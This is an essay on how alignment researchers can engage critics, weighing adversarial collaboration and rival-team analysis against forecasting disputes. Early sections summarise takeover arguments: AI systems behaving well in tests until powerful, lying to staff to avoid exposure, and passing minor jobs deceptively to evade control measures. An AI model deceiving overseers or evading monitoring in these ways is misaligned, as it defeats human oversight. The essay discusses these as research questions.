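# How Alignment Researchers Can Engage Their Strongest Critics: Methods and Evidence

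## Who the critics are and what better judgment would mean

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is needed because companies train large language models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. A company trains a neural network on a vast body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and a written set of rules, but has no direct way to check whether the model has learned those rules. Some researchers look for better training methods, and some run behavioural tests on finished models. Others practise interpretability, which means examining a network's internal workings to find out what it computes. Alignment researchers work at universities, non-profit institutes and the companies that build the most capable models.

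Many alignment researchers fear a catastrophe. The usual argument is that an AI system able to plan over long periods would pursue some goal. Training shapes goals only indirectly, so the system's goal might differ from the one its developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable enough system would have reason to gain power, and to behave well in tests until it had that power. If AI systems also take over the work of improving AI, people might have only months to notice the problem. Researchers in the field do not all accept this argument. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer questioned 17 specialists, who were not a random sample, for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Seven accepted to some degree the account of a misaligned system taking over, two disagreed with it outright,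 and some stressed extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions.

### What the critics reject

Critics of alignment research have little else in common. It helps to sort them by what they want researchers to give up.

Some critics dispute how large the danger is or how soon it will come. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, put the chance of human extinction from AI well below the figure that AI specialists gave. According to the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, they also gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change society over decades,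 as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means. The writer Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and denies that the leading companies have any idea how to build a superintelligence. Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments cast doubt only on the predicted speed and scale of change, not on its direction.

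AI ethics researchers mostly object to the priorities of alignment research. They study harms that automated systems do now, such as biased decisions about people's loans or benefits, and they complain that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from those harms. Amber Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) says that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the policy conversation that September, which Sinha says happens at least once a year.

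Critics also object to the field's ties to AI companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who tell the public that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. If that is right, research on controlling superintelligence helps to sell it. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of The Maybe's podcast, Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI explains how such forecasts can fulfil themselves. Firms that believe the forecast buy the product and reorganise around it, which makes the forecast come true. Insiders share some of this unease. When FAR.AI asked specialists about the field's mistakes, several named its support for the leading companies, which they thought had contributed to a race.

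Campaigners for a pause or a stop oppose continuing AI development. The non-profit Future of Life Institute asked in a 2023 open letter for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a milder plan in July, under which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the work over perhaps a decade. Many of these people share the alignment researchers' fear and object that the researchers still help the companies. The field is also divided, since some of FAR.AI's interviewees listed advocacy of a pause among the field's mistakes.

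Other critics think any brake on AI is harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause the deaths of people the technology would have saved. President Trump argued from national rivalry in a September 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Sinha quotes, saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Narayanan and Kapoor do not belong in this group, though they are sometimes placed in it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they oppose broad restrictions on which models companies may release, partly because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months. But they want governments to require transparency and audits, and to pay for stronger defences in hospitals, schools and power grids.

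An answer that satisfies one of these groups may do nothing to satisfy another. Many alignment researchers regard Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" label as the sceptical extreme, but the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) criticised it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### Two pictures of the future from April 2025

Two publications of April 2025 gave the argument about the size and date of the danger its fixed points.

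*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in dated episodes, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI agents to speed up its own research. A multiplier measures the speed-up. At 1.5, the company makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would otherwise have taken a week and a half. The multiplier is 4 when AI surpasses human programmers, 25 when it surpasses human AI researchers, and 2,000 for full superintelligence, which arrives by the end of 2027. The systems acquire goals of their own and lie to staff about research that could expose them. If OpenBrain races on, its AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. If it slows down, outside researchers help it build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues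 meant this as a forecast, not advice. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages: inventing methods, building products, getting users to adopt them and slowly reorganizing institutions. They argue that each stage can only go so fast. Factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign the factory floor. Hospitals bought a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in tests but missed two thirds of cases in use; one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to take decades, even if research on methods becomes arbitrarily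 fast.

Their second argument is about control. *AI 2027* assumes that very capable systems will end up with power, so safety depends on what those systems want. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny them that power through audits, monitoring, narrow access permissions and automatic shut-offs. They argue that a reckless system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. One objection is that a deceptive system would pass the minor jobs on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might find out.

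The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users and hardly at all on the most cautious. They point out that hospitals may hesitate to use sepsis software, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. They expect it within two to ten years and think it will overcome the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the obstacles are external to the technology, so improving its design can't remove them.

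By late 2026 the evidence on research speed favoured the *AI 2027* team. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress on their numerical measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to 75%. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged this to be five months ahead of the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark of September 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement now looks wrong. Their central claim is about effects on society, though, and the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their views on safety, agrees that the effects on growth and employment so far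 look like those of an ordinary technology.

The dispute matters for policy because each side's remedy worsens the danger the other fears. Restricting powerful models to a few companies and governments might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in those institutions. Spreading the models widely would disperse power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A compromise could fail to prevent either danger. Members of the two groups have since written a joint essay on where they agree.

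### Hostile critics and radical critics

Hostile critics attack their target's competence, motives or legitimacy as well as its claims. Radical critics reject a field's basic premises or call for all its work to stop. People probably confuse the two because both kinds of criticism are unpleasant to receive.

Eryk Salvaggio is among the most courteous critics, but his disagreement is radical. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) describes people who worry about AI risk as well-meaning experts, not "cynics and frauds". It then rejects nearly everything they build on: the evidence for a path to human-level AI is "flimsy", confidence in it is a kind of faith, and the belief is dangerous because it leads people to trust brittle software. By contrast, a commenter who called a forecasting team charlatans and pointed out that a formula in their spreadsheet counts one year twice would be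 hostile but not radical, since the team could fix the formula in an afternoon without giving up any of their beliefs. Newport is both hostile and radical, calling recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" and denying that it will work.

A research group that selects its critics by their manners will therefore miss the spreadsheet correction. It may also listen politely to the radical critic and change nothing. Salvaggio reports something close to this from policy meetings, where people who voice doubts gain credibility by first apologising for sounding like sceptics. This is one observer's impression, but it describes how a discussion can become more civil while losing its deepest objection.

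### What engagement might improve

Engaging with critics takes time, so it matters what a research community hopes to gain from it. Five gains are plausible, and a method can produce one without the others.

Forecast accuracy is the easiest aspect of judgment to quantify. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the mathematics medal scored about 0.95.

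The score is nearly useless for forecasts of existential catastrophe. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If the deadline passes safely, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, and a gap that small on a single question is almost no evidence of who judged better. Researchers have to score questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill at those carries over.

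An error is corrected when someone finds a mistake in data, code or reasoning and the work changes as a result. This is easiest when authors show their working. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. It listed the reasons, including a higher estimate of how fast AI capabilities were doubling, so a critic could attack each one separately. But new data can also lead to corrections without any critics. In January 2026 the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Anyone who credits engagement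 with a correction therefore has to ask whether the authors would have made it anyway.

A simple test of whether someone understands an opponent's argument is whether they can restate it in a way the opponent accepts. Intelligent people acting in good faith can fail this test. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to produce perfect forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had been writing about people equipped with tools and training, and had said that biology was irrelevant. After reading the reply several times, they still could not tell where they and Alexander disagreed.

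Knowing where the dispute lies is a separate achievement. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute, and opponents may have different cruxes. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they expect slow effects with or without it. Two people who differ in this way could settle the question of self-improvement, and only one would have a reason to change their view of the larger dispute. Debate can narrow the disagreement. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate in which Lifland and Kapoor agreed that human-level AI would not come overnight, and Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower course was plausible.

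The other four matter because they lead to better decisions, such as which research to fund, whether to release a model and what to ask of a government. Decisions are also the hardest to judge, because the outcome of a choice doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible. They can improve even when beliefs don't change. Narayanan and Kapoor value common ground on policy more than agreement in belief, and they point to transparency rules, which help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

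This list deliberately omits convergence. People sometimes move towards each other because one of them has learned something, but they also do so because they are tired, outnumbered, or have come to like each other, and they can converge on a falsehood. If every AI specialist in the 2022 tournament had adopted the superforecasters' 2.3%, the two groups would have agreed perfectly on a very bad forecast.

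Two sides can reach agreement while their forecasts become less accurate. Suppose one side gives an event a 2% chance and the other 60%, and after a weekend together both say 20%. If the event happens, their average Brier score, which measures squared error, has risen from 0.56 to 0.64. If they had both moved to the midpoint, 31%, it would have fallen to 0.48. But they could have got that improvement without a conversation, by averaging their two numbers, because under squared error the midpoint always scores better than the two separate forecasts do on average. So when opponents meet and their joint accuracy improves, the improvement counts in favour of the meeting only if it is larger than averaging would have produced.

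## The case for joint studies with opponents

Most scientific disputes take place in journals. One group publishes a critique, its target replies, the critic answers, and the editor eventually ends the exchange. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "angry science". In his experience, critics caricature the target's position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and claim to have destroyed all of it, and hardly anyone concedes a point. He disliked these exchanges so much that he stopped answering hostile papers.

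Kahneman's alternative was adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, agreeing beforehand which results would count against each side. He stopped expecting the loser to admit defeat after a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would find within minutes a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. When his theory later failed a test she had designed, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, people struggle to see how their theory could survive an unwelcome result, but once they have the result, they can work backwards from it and usually find a small amendment that makes the theory fit.

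Kahneman's case for joint studies rests on who chooses the experiments, so it holds even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers working alone tend to pick experiments that are likely to support their view, mostly without noticing, while an opponent pushes for ones likely to contradict it. Onlookers can then see which theory keeps having to be revised to fit the results, even if its proponents can't. Failed replications, rather than joint studies, had a similar effect on behavioural priming, the claim that slight cues, such as words about old age, change how people act. According to Kahneman, the priming researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the idea.

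Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) make a related argument in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. In the past decade, psychologists have adopted reforms such as preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. This stops researchers from changing the plan to suit the results, but not from planning to use a measure that favours their theory. Some disputes also last for years only because two groups use the same word for different things, and opponents have to discover this to agree on a test.

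According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. Stephen Ceci and colleagues argue that adversarial collaborations supply severe tests. This is plausible, since an opponent has good reason to look for an experiment that a false theory would fail. But even a motivated opponent can't make a test severe if its measurements are too insensitive or its criteria for passing are too lenient. Both problems arose when neuroscientists used adversarial collaborations to test theories of consciousness.

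### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol with eight points. Later teams added preregistration and a stricter separation between the opponents and the data. In its current form the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The opponents state their claims and work out where these conflict. Ideally they do so when one of them is about to write a critique of the other.
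2. They agree on measures that both sides regard as fair.
3. Each side writes down what it expects to find, which results would change its mind at least to some extent, and how it would interpret a result it does not expect.
4. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter keeps the record of predictions, settles quarrels about design and controls the data.
5. They preregister the design, the predictions and the analysis.
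6. The arbiter or a neutral laboratory runs the study. Each side may then propose one further experiment.
7. They publish together, stating what they agree on and adding separate discussions of what they don't.

The protocol asks both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side then gets only one chance to act on objections it thinks of after seeing the results. If one opponent refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other alone, so neither side can suppress an unwelcome result by walking out.

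### From goal setting to Linda

Mellers and colleagues acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that the method they had presented as new was not, after hearing from the psychologist Edwin Locke, who had mediated a similar study in 1988. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from SIOP, the American society of organisational psychologists, describes the dispute. Gary Latham held that letting people take part in setting their goals made little difference to their commitment or performance. Miriam Erez held that it mattered, and both had data. With Locke's help, they reviewed each other's studies and designed joint experiments. Their findings turned out to be compatible, and most of the conflict came from how experimenters had assigned goals to the people who had no say in them. Erez had only told these people the goal, whereas Latham had also given them reasons for it.

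Few disputes end so neatly, and the 2001 case is more typical. The paper records each side's predictions clearly enough for a reader to see who was wrong about what.

In the early 1980s Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given people a description of a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation for this error, known as the conjunction effect, was that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

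Ralph Hertwig and others found that the error disappeared when they asked about frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky answered that it came back if different people estimated the two numbers, so that nobody could compare them. Hertwig then objected to their wording. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean people who are both or people who are either, just as "friends and colleagues" on a guest list usually means everyone in the two groups. People who read the phrase the second way would be right to give a higher number. Hertwig tested this on students in Munich, who estimated on average that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate fell to 125.

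At this point the two sides began to work together. Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous but did not believe that it had misled the participants. He also agreed that "who are" would remove the effect, because he thought it gave the logic away. That phrase could not separate the two theories, then. Hertwig proposed "and are" as a clear alternative and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman accepted the wording and predicted that the effect would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated only one of the phrases, and in the first experiment also estimated an unrelated "filler", the number of high school teachers. These were the average estimates, out of 100 people like Linda:

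| Phrase | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers *who are* feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not used |

The first experiment matched Kahneman's prediction for "and are" but contradicted both men's predictions for "who are". A parallel story about a man called James produced no conjunction effect with any wording. Hertwig suspected that the fillers were influencing the results, so he used his turn to remove them. The effect then survived only with the ambiguous "and", as his theory implied. Kahneman used his turn to add five fillers and a ranking task, and the effect appeared with both "and" and "and are".

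Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much. Both men concluded that a filler makes people compare categories, which makes the error more likely. They disagreed about the rest. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation refuted by the first and third experiments, though he admitted that the second had completely surprised him. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor. He also pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for "and are", so an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing fillers.

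Mellers and colleagues counted this as a success because, in their view, a collaboration should produce surprises and testable hypotheses but need not produce agreement. They set that standard themselves, after the event, so it deserves some suspicion. A better argument for their collaboration is that it left a question precise enough for other researchers to test. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda, none for James, and no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation. The replication atlas that includes FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists the outcome as mixed.

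### Rival theories of consciousness

The disputes over goals and over Linda were fairly narrow. Consciousness research is a harder case. The opponents disagreed about almost everything, and outsiders attacked one of the two theories as illegitimate while the project was under way.

Lucia Melloni and a group of like-minded scientists began planning the project in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). They chose two theories of consciousness to test. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across widely connected networks, above all through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. The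 two camps agreed on the predictions with a group of neutral researchers, and *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out these predictions two years before the main results were published. A Templeton foundation funded the work and, by Kahneman's account, was spending 20 million dollars on five such projects.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome. The study's 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few rare targets. Researchers recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 people, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and with electrodes already implanted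 inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the MRI and magnetic-field recordings, they tuned their methods on a third of the participants and ran the real tests on the rest.

The first prediction concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. A computer program using signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a person was seeing a face or an object. With signals from the prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. These results fit both theories. But people also see which way a face is turned, and the prefrontal signals contained almost no information about this. Workspace theorists now have to explain how people can be conscious of a detail that the workspace doesn't seem to contain.

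The second prediction was about timing. Integrated information theory implies that activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the image does. The team found 25 electrodes out of 657 where this happened, enough for the prediction to pass. Workspace theory implies two bursts in the prefrontal cortex, one when the image appears and one when it disappears. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

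The third prediction concerned connections between regions. Integrated information theory required parts of the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, but the team found only brief synchrony at the wrong frequencies. Workspace theory required a short-lived link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects. The team did not find this link with the measure it had chosen in advance, but did find it with a different measure it tried afterwards.

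By Mayo's standard, some of these results are much stronger evidence than others. The missing second burst is strong evidence against the workspace prediction, because the same equipment detected such bursts in visual areas and the first burst in the prefrontal cortex. The missing synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, since only 12 electrodes sat in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's pass on the second prediction is only weak support for it. Ferrante and colleagues describe their rules as lenient, since sustained activity for any one feature of the image was enough to avoid failure. The theory therefore passed even though information about the direction of a face faded after half a second.

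As one would expect, neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory read the results as confirming that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They counted the first two predictions as successes and acknowledged that the third was unsupported. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists published their own reading of the same data. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. This was too pessimistic about at least one camp, since the supporters of integrated information theory admitted a failure on a central prediction.

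Writing in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth found the failed predictions most interesting and thought the main proponents were very unlikely to change their minds. He also regretted that the predictions did not test the core of either theory. The team could test where in the brain each theory places consciousness, but could not directly test whether consciousness *is* integrated information or global broadcasting. A theorist whose prediction about location fails can therefore revise the location and keep the theory.

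This limitation mattered when hostility broke out. The team announced its first results at a conference in New York in 2023. By that September an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience was circulating, and more than 100 academics signed it. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes a concern that policymakers who hear this charge loudly enough may conclude that all consciousness research is pseudoscience. The quarrel continued in *Nature Neuroscience*. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge critically and tried to draw constructive lessons from the clash.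 In Seth's own summary, the charge was unwarranted and the theory's defenders had also argued badly.

The letter was hostile and radical, in the senses used earlier, since it attacked a theory's legitimacy and rejected its premises. Seven years of joint work could not answer it, because the critics said that nobody can test the core of the theory, and the collaborators had deliberately tested something else. The two groups may both have been right. But the method worked well between the two camps that had signed the agreement. They stayed to the end, co-authored a paper that embarrassed them both, and have gone on working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice, and its authors include Tononi and a leading workspace theorist.

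I would expect the same division in alignment research.

A joint study with people who doubt the speed of AI progress might clarify that dispute considerably, but it would do nothing to satisfy people who object to the field's ties with AI companies.

### What remains when opponents agree on the data

Some collaborators agree on every number and still draw different conclusions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) examined a long-running dispute in political psychology. One view is that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, another is that the two sides are about equally rigid, and a third is that extremists on both sides are the most rigid. The team included researchers who had published in support of each view.

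The researchers began by listing 44 ways in which psychologists had measured rigidity. Each adversary rated all of them, and the only one acceptable to everyone was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. The team then tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. In one pair, the first statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, which had 6,181 participants in total, people rated how accurate a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again.

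Most people moved towards the evidence, whatever their politics. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. Across both studies, people who were one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and people who were one standard deviation closer to either extreme moved between 1.0 and 1.5 points less. Bowes and colleagues agreed that these effects were very small. They also agreed that some of them could read the effects as support for the first school, because the differences were mostly in the predicted direction, and others as support for the second, because the differences were so close to zero.

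The team could have prevented this by fixing in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, but they chose not to because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. The consciousness researchers did set pass marks, so their readers can at least see who failed. Giving every adversary a veto over the measures removes biased ones, but it might also remove a measure that favours one side because that side is correct. Even so, the result is useful to outsiders, because the large differences found in earlier studies did not appear on the only measure that all the experts trusted.

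Kahneman's most satisfying collaboration involved no decisive experiment. Gary Klein led a community of applied psychologists who admired expert intuition and largely rejected Kahneman's work on its failures. The two spent six or seven years working out when to trust intuition and agreed on three conditions. They never came to share an outlook, and Klein still enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules leading to stupid mistakes, while Kahneman preferred stories about smug experts failing. Both also had to overcome objections from their own colleagues, who didn't want them to collaborate. Disputes about the distant future resemble this case more than the Linda case because no experiment can settle them soon. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk therefore relied on forecasts and long discussion.

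Much of the work in a joint study is finding exactly where the two sides disagree, and language models may be able to help. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried this in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), on a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered studies, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. The error did grow when the group was also a local minority, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the data. This convergence is more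 reassuring than convergence after conversation alone, because both camps had helped design the test. But the team did not compare their approach with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so it is unclear how much the models contributed.

### What the participants report

Isch and colleagues searched for published adversarial collaborations and surveyed the participants. They wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Three of the 29 had served as arbiters.

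Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly at the start, when the two sides had to argue out every choice of method. Some thought this saved trouble later, because nobody could complain about a design they had approved. When asked about personal conflict, respondents most often said there had been none. No one rated the resulting paper below their other work, and most rated it higher. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, though nine of these only under particular circumstances.

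About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Usually they had refined a theory or learned where it applied, and hardly anyone had abandoned one. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Nobody thought the results had favoured the opponent. It is very unlikely that only the winners answered the survey, so at least some respondents probably interpreted the results too favourably to themselves.

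Some arbiters became more sceptical of their own field. One came to believe that many psychologists design experiments in ways that help a favoured argument. Arbiters were especially well placed to notice this, because they saw the study each team would have run alone and could tell that the two studies would have led to confident and opposite conclusions. Their accounts are perhaps the best evidence in the survey for Kahneman's claim about biased design, since they don't rely on the adversaries' opinions of themselves.

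The finding about conflict deserves much less confidence, because everyone who answered had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one. Isch and colleagues knew of one project that had broken down, with the two sides publishing separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Other failures probably produced no paper, so the search would have missed them. If bitter quarrels tend to end collaborations, a survey of completed ones will find few such quarrels, even if they are common. Kahneman's recollections are less positive than the survey averages. He found the work with Hertwig "sometimes quite unpleasant" because both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, although they remained on cordial terms afterward.

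The survey also has no comparison group, and two of its three authors, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, are prominent advocates of the method. The participants' joint papers may have been better than their other work, as they reported, but much of the improvement might have come from larger samples, preregistration and neutral data collection. Seth points out that any scientist can adopt preregistration and openness without working with an opponent. Only a comparison with equally careful studies run by one side alone could show how much the opponent adds, and none of these projects made one.

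The participants' main advice is to choose adversaries who are open, calm, friendly and willing to learn. An alignment group that followed this advice would exclude many of its fiercest critics, including some who have found real errors. When a theory's leading proponents refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent researchers who have worked with them. The study could then go ahead, but the leading critics would have promised nothing and could disown the result.

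## The case for appointing a rival team

An adversarial collaboration requires both sides to agree to take part, and people who have done it advise choosing agreeable opponents. An organisation that wants tougher criticism can try competitive analysis, which means giving the same evidence to a second team, chosen to challenge the first team's conclusions, and comparing the two answers. The teams don't have to agree on a test, sign a joint paper or get along.

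Senator Malcolm Wallop made the case for rival teams in a statement attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). He argued that experts in a bureaucracy spend years building a position and acquire an interest in defending it, so they won't look for their own errors. When they disagree, he thought, they settle on wording hedged enough to fit any outcome. He wanted separate teams instead, each making the best case it could from the evidence. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, another senator on the committee, thought that every organisation becomes set in its way of thinking and that outsiders are a healthy corrective.

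On this view, the outsiders should disagree with the insiders from the start, because people who think the organisation is wrong have a reason to check its work thoroughly. A neutral reviewer might let a familiar assumption pass, and a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever their own, might not argue very hard.

Both senators were defending the best-known test of the idea. In 1976 the CIA let three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, examine its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write their own assessments.

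### The charge against the estimates

Every year the American intelligence agencies produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. The CIA led the drafting, and the State Department and the military services could record dissents. The estimate could influence tens of billions of dollars of defence spending and the American position in arms talks.

The estimators had a poor record, which Garthoff reviews year by year in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, and they had erred in both directions. In December 1957, soon after the launch of Sputnik, they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They then overcorrected, and in 1964 they forecast between 400 and 700 missiles by mid-1970, when it had 1,371. Their long-range forecasts stayed too low for most of the decade, because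 they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND research institute, published an article accusing the intelligence agencies of persistent underestimation. According to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, the article set off a broad debate among intelligence officials, and Daniel Graham, the new head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, formally asked the administration to deal with the estimates' shortcomings. Two years later the CIA doubled its figure for Soviet military spending. This was a weaker admission of error than it seemed, because the new figure meant that the Soviet Union had paid more for its weapons than the CIA had thought, not that it had more of them. *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a State Department collection of official documents, records that Defense Secretary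 Donald Rumsfeld told President Ford the change made "no difference in their force strength".

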